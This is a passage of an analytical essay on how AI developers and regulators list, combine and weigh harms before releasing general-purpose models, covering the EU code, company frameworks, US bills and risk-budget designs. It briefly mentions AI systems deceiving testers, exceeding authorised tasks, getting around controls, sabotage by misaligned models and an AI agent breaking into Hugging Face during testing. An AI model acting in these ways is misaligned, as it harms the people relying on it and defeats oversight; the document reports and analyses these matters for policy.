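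Kaplan and Garrick are right that a number is always available, and directors who decide to release a model act as if they had one. But a number that could just as well have been ten times higher should carry less weight than one from accident records. The uncertainty in the malware example has also lessened, because companies can now count attempted misuse of models already in service. Uncertainty remains greatest for a new model with abilities that its predecessors lacked, and last year's list of harms is also most likely to be out of date for such a model.

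### Searching for hazards systematically

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to make the list of harms depend less on what assessors happen to think of. Probabilistic risk assessment is a family of methods that engineers use to estimate the risk of rare failures in nuclear plants and spacecraft. In a power grid, for example, they can map the generators, lines and transformers, find out how often each part fails and combine the rates. They cannot do the same for a neural network, because it does not divide into components with known failure rates.

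Wisakanto and colleagues begin with what they call aspects of an AI system. These include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances, meaning what its situation allows it to do, such as running programs or sending emails. Assessors sample possible hazards across these aspects and the areas of life they might affect. They then trace the chain of causes between an aspect and a harm, working forward from the aspect and backward from the harm. They break complicated scenarios into smaller parts, estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. Finally, they use a workbook to combine the results into a report card for the whole system.

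Suppose a model knows a lot of chemistry and can order goods online. An assessor who considers each aspect separately may see a good tutor and a convenient shopping assistant. If she has to consider them together, or works backwards from a poisoned water supply, she is more likely to notice that the model could help someone buy ingredients without attracting attention. The number of combinations grows quickly, though. Thirty aspects form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so somebody has to choose which ones assessors will examine.

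This kind of search is best at finding risks that people would recognise at once if anyone mentioned them, which Wisakanto and colleagues call "unknown knowns". Written records also let an outsider see which combinations the assessors skipped, which is impossible if they just met and made a list. The search does much less for "unknown unknowns", the risks that nobody is aware of or understands. For those, they recommend repeated assessment and an ample buffer, and they acknowledge that no current method can guarantee safety. Deciding how large the buffer should be raises the same question as the "other" row.

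Testing the model does not show whether the list is complete either. If testers fail to get a dangerous ability out of a model, the model may lack the ability or the testers may have used the wrong methods, so tests establish only a minimum for what it can do. A workbook with hundreds of entries may well also reassure its readers more than it should. In the car study, removing large parts of the fault tree had little effect on how complete people thought it was.

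### Harm without an incident

Some harms never occur as incidents that anyone could log. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that seemingly minor risks can combine and amplify one another in ways that analyzing components separately misses. Slovic and colleagues write that experts are often slow to detect cumulative effects. For example, people had long known that accidents killed coal miners, but they were slow to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems.

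People compiling lists are also likely to overlook such harms. In the surveys that Slovic and colleagues describe, participants judged that accidents killed about as many people as diseases, though diseases killed about 15 times as many. Participants tended to underestimate deaths from unspectacular causes that kill one person at a time.

Event risk includes the risk that an unwanted state of affairs exists, so a slow harm can in principle go on the list, but someone has to choose a threshold and a date for it.

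**Small effects that add up.** Suppose a chatbot gives slightly poor financial advice that costs each of 50 million users $4 a year. Nobody complains about $4, and a reviewer who reads one conversation at a time finds nothing serious, but the users lose $200 million between them. An assessor can write this harm as the event "Users lose more than $100 million by the end of the year." That event excludes a loss of $99 million, so the assessor should use several thresholds, as with numbers of deaths. Some thresholds are natural. A lake can absorb some acid without much damage, but at around pH 5 most fish eggs fail to hatch. Restating these harms as events loses little, but someone has to be measuring the lake, or adding up the $4 losses, before anyone has a reason to worry.

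**Structural change.** An activity can also change the conditions in which other harms occur. Slovic and colleagues give the example of dams and levees, which make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain. The damage from each flood can grow so much that the average yearly loss is higher than before. In a hypothetical town, the yearly chance of a flood might fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 50 while the damage from each flood rises from $10 million to $100 million. The expected loss would then double from $1 million to $2 million a year.

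Something similar could happen if a model catches most mistakes in hospital prescriptions and hospitals respond by employing fewer pharmacists to check doses. An assessor could add an event to the list, such as "by 2035, most hospitals have nobody who checks doses by hand", but this event harms no one by itself. If she assigns it no damage, it adds nothing to the total, and if she assigns it the damage from the poisonings that would follow, she may count them twice, because they also belong in the row for wrong doses. It makes more sense to change the figures in that row so that wrong doses become rarer but more often fatal. Listing the loss of manual checks as a separate event leaves out its connection to wrong doses.

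**Gradual loss of human influence.** People might hand one kind of decision after another to AI systems, each time for a good reason, until they could no longer take the decisions back. This is the hardest of these harms to restate as a specific event. The statement "By the end of 2040, AI systems make more than half of a government's decisions without human review" gives a date and a threshold, but it counts a parking fine and a declaration of war as one decision each, and nothing important changes between 49% and 51%. It could also remain false if officials reviewed decisions in name only and approved all of them.

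A better threshold would be whether people could still change course. "The benefits office could not pay claims for a month without its AI system" is an event that someone can test by switching the system off. But this event covers only one office and doesn't explain why the loss would be bad. Few people regret that lifts no longer need operators. Whether handing over a decision is a loss depends partly on whether people wanted to hand it over and could change their minds, and they may disagree about both.

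An assessment that asks whether a harm will occur by a certain date can miss any slow harm if the date is too early. Suppose an office leaves 10% of its decisions to an AI system without review, the share rises by five percentage points a year, and the assessor has set the threshold for harm at 60%. If she looks one year ahead each time, she will correctly conclude in her first nine assessments that the office will not reach the threshold within the year. In the tenth, she will conclude that it almost certainly will, but by then the staff who knew how to do the work may have left. She could avoid this by looking further ahead than the period the decision covers, or by reporting the yearly rise itself.

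### What an overall verdict can hide

The psychological evidence suggests that people who drop the list and judge the release as a whole will often set the figure too low, even though "some serious harm follows" is true whichever harm occurs. "Some serious harm" is a packed description, like "none of the above" on the doctors' short list, and an assessor with no list is in a worse position than the people who saw half a fault tree. If she judges the harms separately and adds up the estimates, she risks setting the figure too high. Using both methods at least exposes a conflict between them. If she puts the whole at 3% and the parts add up to 9%, one of the estimates has to change.

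A single total can also hide how much of the estimate is guesswork. Suppose two releases each carry a 3% risk of serious harm. In the first, 2.8 points come from a well-studied flaw and 0.2 points from the "other" row. In the second, these figures are reversed. The directors could reduce the first risk by repairing the flaw, but they can do little about the second except release the model to a few people, watch closely and be ready to withdraw it. They cannot tell which situation they are in if the report gives only the 3%.

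Kaplan and Garrick would object to the single figure too. They want a family of curves, which also shows how uncertain the analysts are about how often each level of damage would occur. But analysts can underestimate their own uncertainty. Slovic and colleagues describe seven internationally known engineers who predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the correct height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. A committee that reviewed the 1975 reactor study was certain that the study's margins of error were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

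Outsiders can criticize a list more easily than a summary. A chemist can point out that a developer's list omits a certain poison, but has no specific claim to correct if the developer says only that "the overall risk is low." The "other" row should be just as open to criticism. If the assessors have almost no basis for a figure, they should enter a wide range, perhaps 0.1% to 10%, and the directors then have to decide whether they would still release the model if the right figure were 10%.

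## How frameworks for general-purpose AI divide and combine harms

Most of the rules that now apply to general-purpose AI list a few severe harms and have the developer judge each one. They differ in whether anyone must then judge the release as a whole. Directors who cannot say whether the chance of a disaster that is not on the list is 0.1% or 10% get little help from these rules.

### The European rules

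The EU's AI Act uses two definitions of risk. The general definition in Article 3(2), which combines probability and severity, applies mostly to systems with an intended purpose, such as sorting job applications. General-purpose models have no such purpose, so the Act has separate rules for models with "systemic risk". Systemic risk comes specifically from the abilities of the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread through the products that other companies build on those models.

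The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The rules therefore apply because of what the developer did, before anyone has named a harm, although the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The developer then has to assess and reduce the systemic risks, so it needs a list of them.

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for further risks, starting from broad types such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and consider whether one risk could trigger others. For each risk, they describe scenarios, model the steps that lead to harm, and estimate how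 probable and severe it is. They then decide whether each risk is acceptable and whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, and they may go ahead only if both answers are yes.

The code calls for an event-based assessment followed by an activity-based one, but the second step is much less developed. The code describes how to set tiers for a single risk, usually according to what a model can do, but developers have to work out how to combine the tiers for different risks. For example, a model might be in the second tier for cyberattacks and the third for manipulation, and there is no formula for combining the two into a total.

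### NIST and the developers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. Its definition of risk, which Banerjee and Raju cite in *CENTRY* (2026), also combines probability and severity. A 2024 supplement lists twelve risks of generative AI, including weapons, environmental damage and copyright breaches. But under the framework, organisations should also decide whether a system's development or deployment should proceed, document the risks they cannot measure, and prepare for previously unknown risks. The framework sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a company could follow every step and still release almost any system.

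OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk belongs on this list only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do without frontier AI. The harm must also be immediate or irreversible. These criteria exclude most slow harms. Bad financial advice that costs each user $4 a year is neither immediate nor irreversible, and a gradual loss of human influence is very hard to measure. When a model reaches the "high" level in one category, OpenAI checks whether its safeguards reduce that category's risk enough, but it has no threshold for the three categories combined.

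An earlier version of the framework gave each model an overall score equal to its highest category score, which is the rule that the modal and normic accounts imply. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o low in three of four categories and medium in the fourth, persuasion, so its overall score was medium. The rule does not work for probabilities, because a model with medium risk in all four categories would get the same overall score as GPT-4o.

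Developers can also remove a harm from their frameworks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now address manipulation through its terms of service, by restricting political campaigning and lobbying and by monitoring how people used its models after release. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* had a section on manipulation, next to loss of control. OpenAI published that document to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, including the European code, which names both risks. Between the 2025 change and May 2026, the company's main framework contained no assessment of manipulation, however good its models had become at it.

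The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. It also covers misalignment, in which an AI system acts on goals that its developers did not intend. Before launching a model that reaches one of these levels, the company reviews the argument that its safeguards are good enough. A model that falls just short of every level may be launched without such a review.

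Anthropic has gone furthest towards judging the whole. The July 2026 version of its policy has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- helping well-funded teams to make new ones
- sabotage by misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily
- automating the work of top research teams, above all in AI

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy set required safeguards for each level of capability, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place. The current policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must analyse the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

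These reports cover Anthropic's "models and actions" on a given date, including all its public models and some internal ones. Because they cover more than a single release, small releases that each look harmless are also considered together. However, a report may be months old when the company decides whether to release something new. Anthropic therefore also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

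The policy also accounts for one interaction between threats. Automated AI research hurts nobody by itself, but Anthropic lists it partly because it could make all the other threats develop very quickly. Anthropic does not claim that the policy is complete, and it leaves less-than-catastrophic harms to its usage rules and other research.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims about misalignment, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The seventh claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient", which in effect means that the list of ways harm could occur is good enough. The other claims depend on this one, but the report gives it only about two pages, compared with about twelve for the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.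 Still, the two pages give critics something definite to dispute. The report then assesses specific pathways to harm before giving an overall assessment of the threat from misalignment.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the independent evaluator METR had questioned the method of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Such agreement is reassuring if the evaluator has its own reasons for the conclusion, but much less so if the evaluator and the company both simply find it plausible.

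### Rules about an activity

Some rules apply to an activity whatever harm it might cause. One is the AI Act's compute threshold. Another is in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down certain AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

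Such thresholds are easy to check and do not depend on anyone's list of harms. But they are crude because training methods improve, so a model trained next year may be more dangerous than this year's largest even if it uses half as much computing.

The people who write these frameworks also have to decide where the activity begins. Sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. As introduced, the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing, so it might well not have applied to the break-in that prompted it.

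When a release requires approval, the approver must judge the release itself. The Center for American Progress, a policy institute, says that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request. In July 2026 the Trump administration cleared the model for a broad launch. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would in effect make this practice law by requiring approval before a company can release an advanced model.

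They consider a draft House bill, the SAFE AI Act, stronger still. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, even if no one had listed the harm beforehand.

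The SAFE AI Act would also regulate development. CAISI, a federal centre that tests AI, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources they put into development. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. California may also regulate development. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports a proposal for a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

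A speed limit gives people time to notice harms that nobody has listed, but it also delays harmless improvements, including safer models. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and the models might change a great deal in that time.

The third bill that Hashim and colleagues discuss, the revised FRONTIER Act, would set no binding federal safety standards. Its original text, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk by both a developer's activities and a list of incident types. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In either case, the harm must come from a single incident of a listed type.

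This definition excludes both a model whose bad advice killed one person in each of 500 incidents and a disaster that nobody could have foreseen. These exclusions matter because, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the original bill would let the government suspend a company's AI development only if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk".

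The same bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than a catastrophe. According to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the definition includes loss of control, theft of a model's weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. These incidents count even if no one is hurt, so the bill would let officials learn about warning signs that fall outside its definition of a catastrophe.

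### When a model fails an alignment test

It is sometimes hard to tell which kind of judgement a company has made. Suppose a developer cancels a release because the model failed its alignment tests. The model deceived the testers more often than earlier models had, and sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks.

Deception is a tendency that makes many harms more likely, including harms that nobody has listed, rather than a harm in the way that an epidemic is. It is not one of OpenAI's three tracked categories. A deceptive model might sabotage a company's code or hide a mistake in a patient's prescription, and its developer would have less reason to trust its other test results. When a developer considers deception, its decision is therefore closer to a judgement about the release than about any one event.

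Still, an alignment test has its own pass mark, like a test for dangerous knowledge of biology. A failure can stop a release without anyone estimating the total harm the release would do. If the model passes, the other harms still need assessing, because the test checks only for this particular fault.

### The case for separate assessment

The best reason to assess harms separately is that they require different expertise. A virologist can judge whether a model's instructions would work in a laboratory, but she probably can't judge whether its code would break into a bank's systems. The safeguards differ too. Anthropic uses filters, restricted access for trusted users and rewards for people who find ways round the filters to guard against weapons misuse. It relies more on monitoring and behavioural tests to guard against sabotage by its own models. A single score for the whole release would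 not show which safeguards need repair.

Another reason is that severities have no common unit. Damage to property can be measured in money, but Gasiola and colleagues point out that money is alien to values such as freedom of expression and democracy. The European Commission said in its impact assessment for the AI Act that it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. In one case, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 in damages to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent abroad, but it would be absurd to use that figure to calculate how many such transfers are as bad as a death.

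Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking severities instead, perhaps with a few coarse grades. Courts do something similar when they decide that one right outweighs another in a particular case. A ranking is enough for judging harms one at a time, but ranks can't be added together. Someone may be sure that a death is worse than the exposure of one medical record but not know how it compares with the exposure of a million records.

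Coarse grades of probability have a similar problem. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives an example in which harmful bias in a language model is rated "critical" in severity and "occasional" in likelihood, meaning a probability between one in 1,000 and one in ten. If ten independent harms fall in that band, the chance that at least one occurs could be from 1% to 65%.

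Naming a specific harm also makes someone answerable for it. If a company states that its model gives novices no significant help with biological weapons, outsiders can test the statement, and the head of the biology team has to explain any failure. It is harder, but possible, to hold someone to the statement that the overall risk is acceptable. Anthropic's policy, for example, gives its chief executive and one named officer the final decision on each Risk Report, and also requires approval from the board and an independent trust when the company relies heavily on marginal risk.

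Khlaaf would divide the assessment by use. She argued in 2023 that general models had too many possible applications for anyone to assess their risk without a defined "operational envelope". Just as a self-driving car may be approved only for certain roads in certain weather, Khlaaf would define the conditions for using an AI system and look for hazards within them. This suits a hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes, but it suits a developer only if the developer can prevent other uses, since a chatbot meant for summaries will still answer questions about poisons unless something stops it.

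### What separate verdicts leave out

Any list of harms has gaps, and assessing harms separately makes it tempting to split a risk into smaller ones. Separate assessment can also miss interactions between harms. Khlaaf criticises methods that examine a system part by part because they overlook failures that emerge from the system as a whole. The same can happen when separate teams examine separate harms. An attacker who can both start an outbreak and shut down hospital computers can kill more people than two attackers who each do one of these things in different years. If biologists test for the first ability and security engineers test for the second, nobody is responsible for considering the two together.

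Weighing harms one at a time can also overcount benefits, because the benefits come from the release as a whole. Suppose a model will save ten lives a year through better diagnoses, and three harms are each expected to kill four people a year. A developer who weighs each harm separately will count the same ten lives against each one and accept all three, even though together they are expected to kill twelve people.

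Gasiola and colleagues describe a "balancing analysis" that starts from a system's expected harm without regulation and the benefits of its intended purpose. It then considers how far regulation would reduce that harm and what regulation would cost companies and the regulator. They think this approach fits the AI Act, which sometimes allows a practice for one purpose and not for another. For example, an employer may not use AI to read workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. The analysis is harder for a general-purpose model because nobody knows all its purposes.

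### Severity first

The AI Act does not explain how to combine probability and severity. The obvious method, calculating expected harm, might classify an extremely severe harm with a tiny probability as a minimal risk. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a different approach, because it bans the police from using remote biometric systems to identify people in public in real time, with some exceptions, regardless of how probable harm is.

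They therefore read the Act as *severity-first*. An assessor first judges how severe a harm would be and estimates its probability only if the severity is above some threshold. A low probability can then lead to lighter rules, as it does when a system in a listed high-risk area poses no significant risk.

Gasiola and colleagues say that starting with severity gives different results from starting with probability. This is true when a regulator has limited time. If it can investigate only ten harms thoroughly, it will study epidemics and attacks on power grids if it picks the most severe, but rude replies and wrong dates if it picks the most probable. The order would not matter with two fixed thresholds, because the same harms would exceed both either way.

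This is a sensible way to use limited time, especially when probabilities are hard to estimate. But an assessor who considers severity first can miss small harms that add up to a large total. The $4 losses from bad financial advice would never reach a severity threshold, however many users had them. Gasiola and colleagues raise a similar worry about social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly. An assessor can address this by applying the threshold to the total harm across all users as well as to each incident. She can't do this for unlisted harms, because she doesn't know how severe they would be.

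### Risk models

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose connecting the separate harms through their causes. They define a risk model as an account of the steps from a source of danger to a harm, with estimates of how likely and how harmful each path is. They criticize most published estimates for stopping at the first step and measuring only what an AI model can do. A score on a biology test is an input to a risk model, but by itself it is of little use for estimating how many people might die.

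In an invented example, 200 people a year try to use a model to make a weapon. Five per cent of them get round its safeguards, and one in 10,000 of those goes on to obtain the materials and succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is:

200 × 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.001 a year

That is about a one in 1,000 chance of an attack each year. If better safeguards stop all but 1% of these people, the chance falls to one in 5,000, even though the model's score on the biology test stays the same.

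Cyberattacks may depend on the same second step, since a trick that bypasses the safeguards for one subject often works for another. Assessors can include this link in a risk model to see which harms are likely to occur together. Touzet and colleagues say published estimates tend to leave out such dependencies.

Khlaaf's paper contains a good objection to the numbers. Engineers can use failure rates for hardware because many parts fail at random, but software fails systematically, which means a flaw causes a failure every time the right conditions occur. The 5% in the example might therefore rise to nearly 100% in a day if somebody publishes a trick that always works. A careful assessor could include that event in the model but would have to estimate how likely it is.

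Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers cannot easily offer such guarantees, because training, rather than human design, determines how a model works inside. As one option, Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits they set in advance.

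### Risk budgets

Banerjee and Raju propose a budget for the total. They define the risk of an AI system as its expected harm over a stated period and set a maximum, B. They then divide both the risk and the budget among three sources: the system's data (D), its hardware (H) and the model itself (M). The system is within its budget if:

R(D) + R(H) + R(M) ≤ B(D) + B(H) + B(M)

Dividing the risk by source means the total can in principle include harms that nobody has named, whereas an assessor who divides by harm has to add an entry for them. But the formula requires a number for how bad every possible outcome is, on a single scale, and rights violations and deaths have no common scale.

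Banerjee and Raju also require each source to stay within its own share, which is stricter than a limit on the total. Suppose the budget is ten units, with two for data, three for hardware and five for the model. A system that uses three units for data, one for hardware and one for the model uses only half of the total but exceeds the limit for data. Exceeding one share may be a useful early warning, but it makes less sense as a reason to stop a release unless the shares were set with some care.

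Banerjee and Raju's method handles interactions between sources of risk poorly. If bad data are dangerous only in combination with a powerful model, the method divides the extra risk among the sources through its ratings, and Banerjee and Raju accept that this split does not describe separate causes. Their monitoring system also infers the state of each source from how the AI system behaves and never observes the expected harm directly, so their guarantees hold only if the inferred ratings match the real risks well enough.

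A developer can reserve part of any budget for unlisted harms. Besides making the budget more complete, this can discourage omissions. Without a reserve, a developer can lower its total by leaving a harm off the list. If the reserve grows with the number of harms that earlier lists missed, as in the example of the team with ten years of lists, past omissions leave less of the budget for listed harms.

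Anthropic's reports and the European code include an overall judgement after the separate ones. This needs no formula or common unit, because people can weigh an epidemic against a loss of privacy even if they cannot explain how. But the overall judgement could become a formality. If every specialist has approved, a chief executive needs a definite reason to refuse, and "these two risks might combine" is easy to dismiss without a risk model that shows how they would.

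### One release under two designs

Suppose a company wants to offer a model to the public for a year. Its assessors and an outside auditor agree on the following figures, which cover only deaths.

| What could happen | Chance in the year | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large outbreak that the model helps cause | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Attack on hospital computers | 50 in 10,000 | 400 | 2 |
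| Small outbreak during an attack on hospital computers | 2 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 0.6 |
| Wrong medical advice | almost certain | about 6, in separate incidents | 6 |
| Unlisted disaster | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Smaller unlisted harms | likely | about 3, in separate incidents | 3 |

The first design is a budget like Banerjee and Raju's, but it lists harms instead of sources and has a single limit of 20 expected deaths. The total is 17.6 expected deaths, so the company may release the model.

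The second design is a risk model with a limit that a regulator has set in advance, as Touzet and colleagues suggest. The chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be no more than 2 in 10,000. Three rows describe such events. If no two of them can happen together, their chances add up to 4 in 10,000, which is over the limit, so the company is not allowed to release the model.

Without the row for the combined attack, the expected deaths would be 17 and the chance of a disaster 2 in 10,000, so both designs would approve the release. Including it raises the expected deaths by less than 4% but doubles the chance of a disaster. It is also the row that separate teams are most likely to miss. The release could pass every test under a framework that sets limits only for the outbreak, the hospital attack and the advice.

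The company now finds a way to close any account that asks for help with both kinds of attack, which removes the combined scenario. Both designs now allow the release. Then the number of patients using the model doubles, and deaths from wrong advice rise from six to twelve. Assuming nothing else changes, since the attackers already had access, expected deaths reach 23. The release now exceeds the budget but stays within the limit on disasters.

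The two designs limit different harms, and neither is wrong. The budget limits the average number of deaths, so 50,000 deaths at once count the same as 50,000 deaths in separate incidents. The other design limits events that could overwhelm hospitals or a government, and does not count people who die one at a time. A regulator who cares about both harms can impose both limits, and the company would then have to prevent the combined attack and improve its medical advice.

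Even together, the two limits don't account for the patients whom the model helps. If it saved 30 lives when its advice killed six people, it may save 60 now that its advice kills twelve. A fixed budget would forbid the version that saves more lives overall. The company could ask for a larger budget, but the regulator would need more than one row of the table to decide whether to agree.
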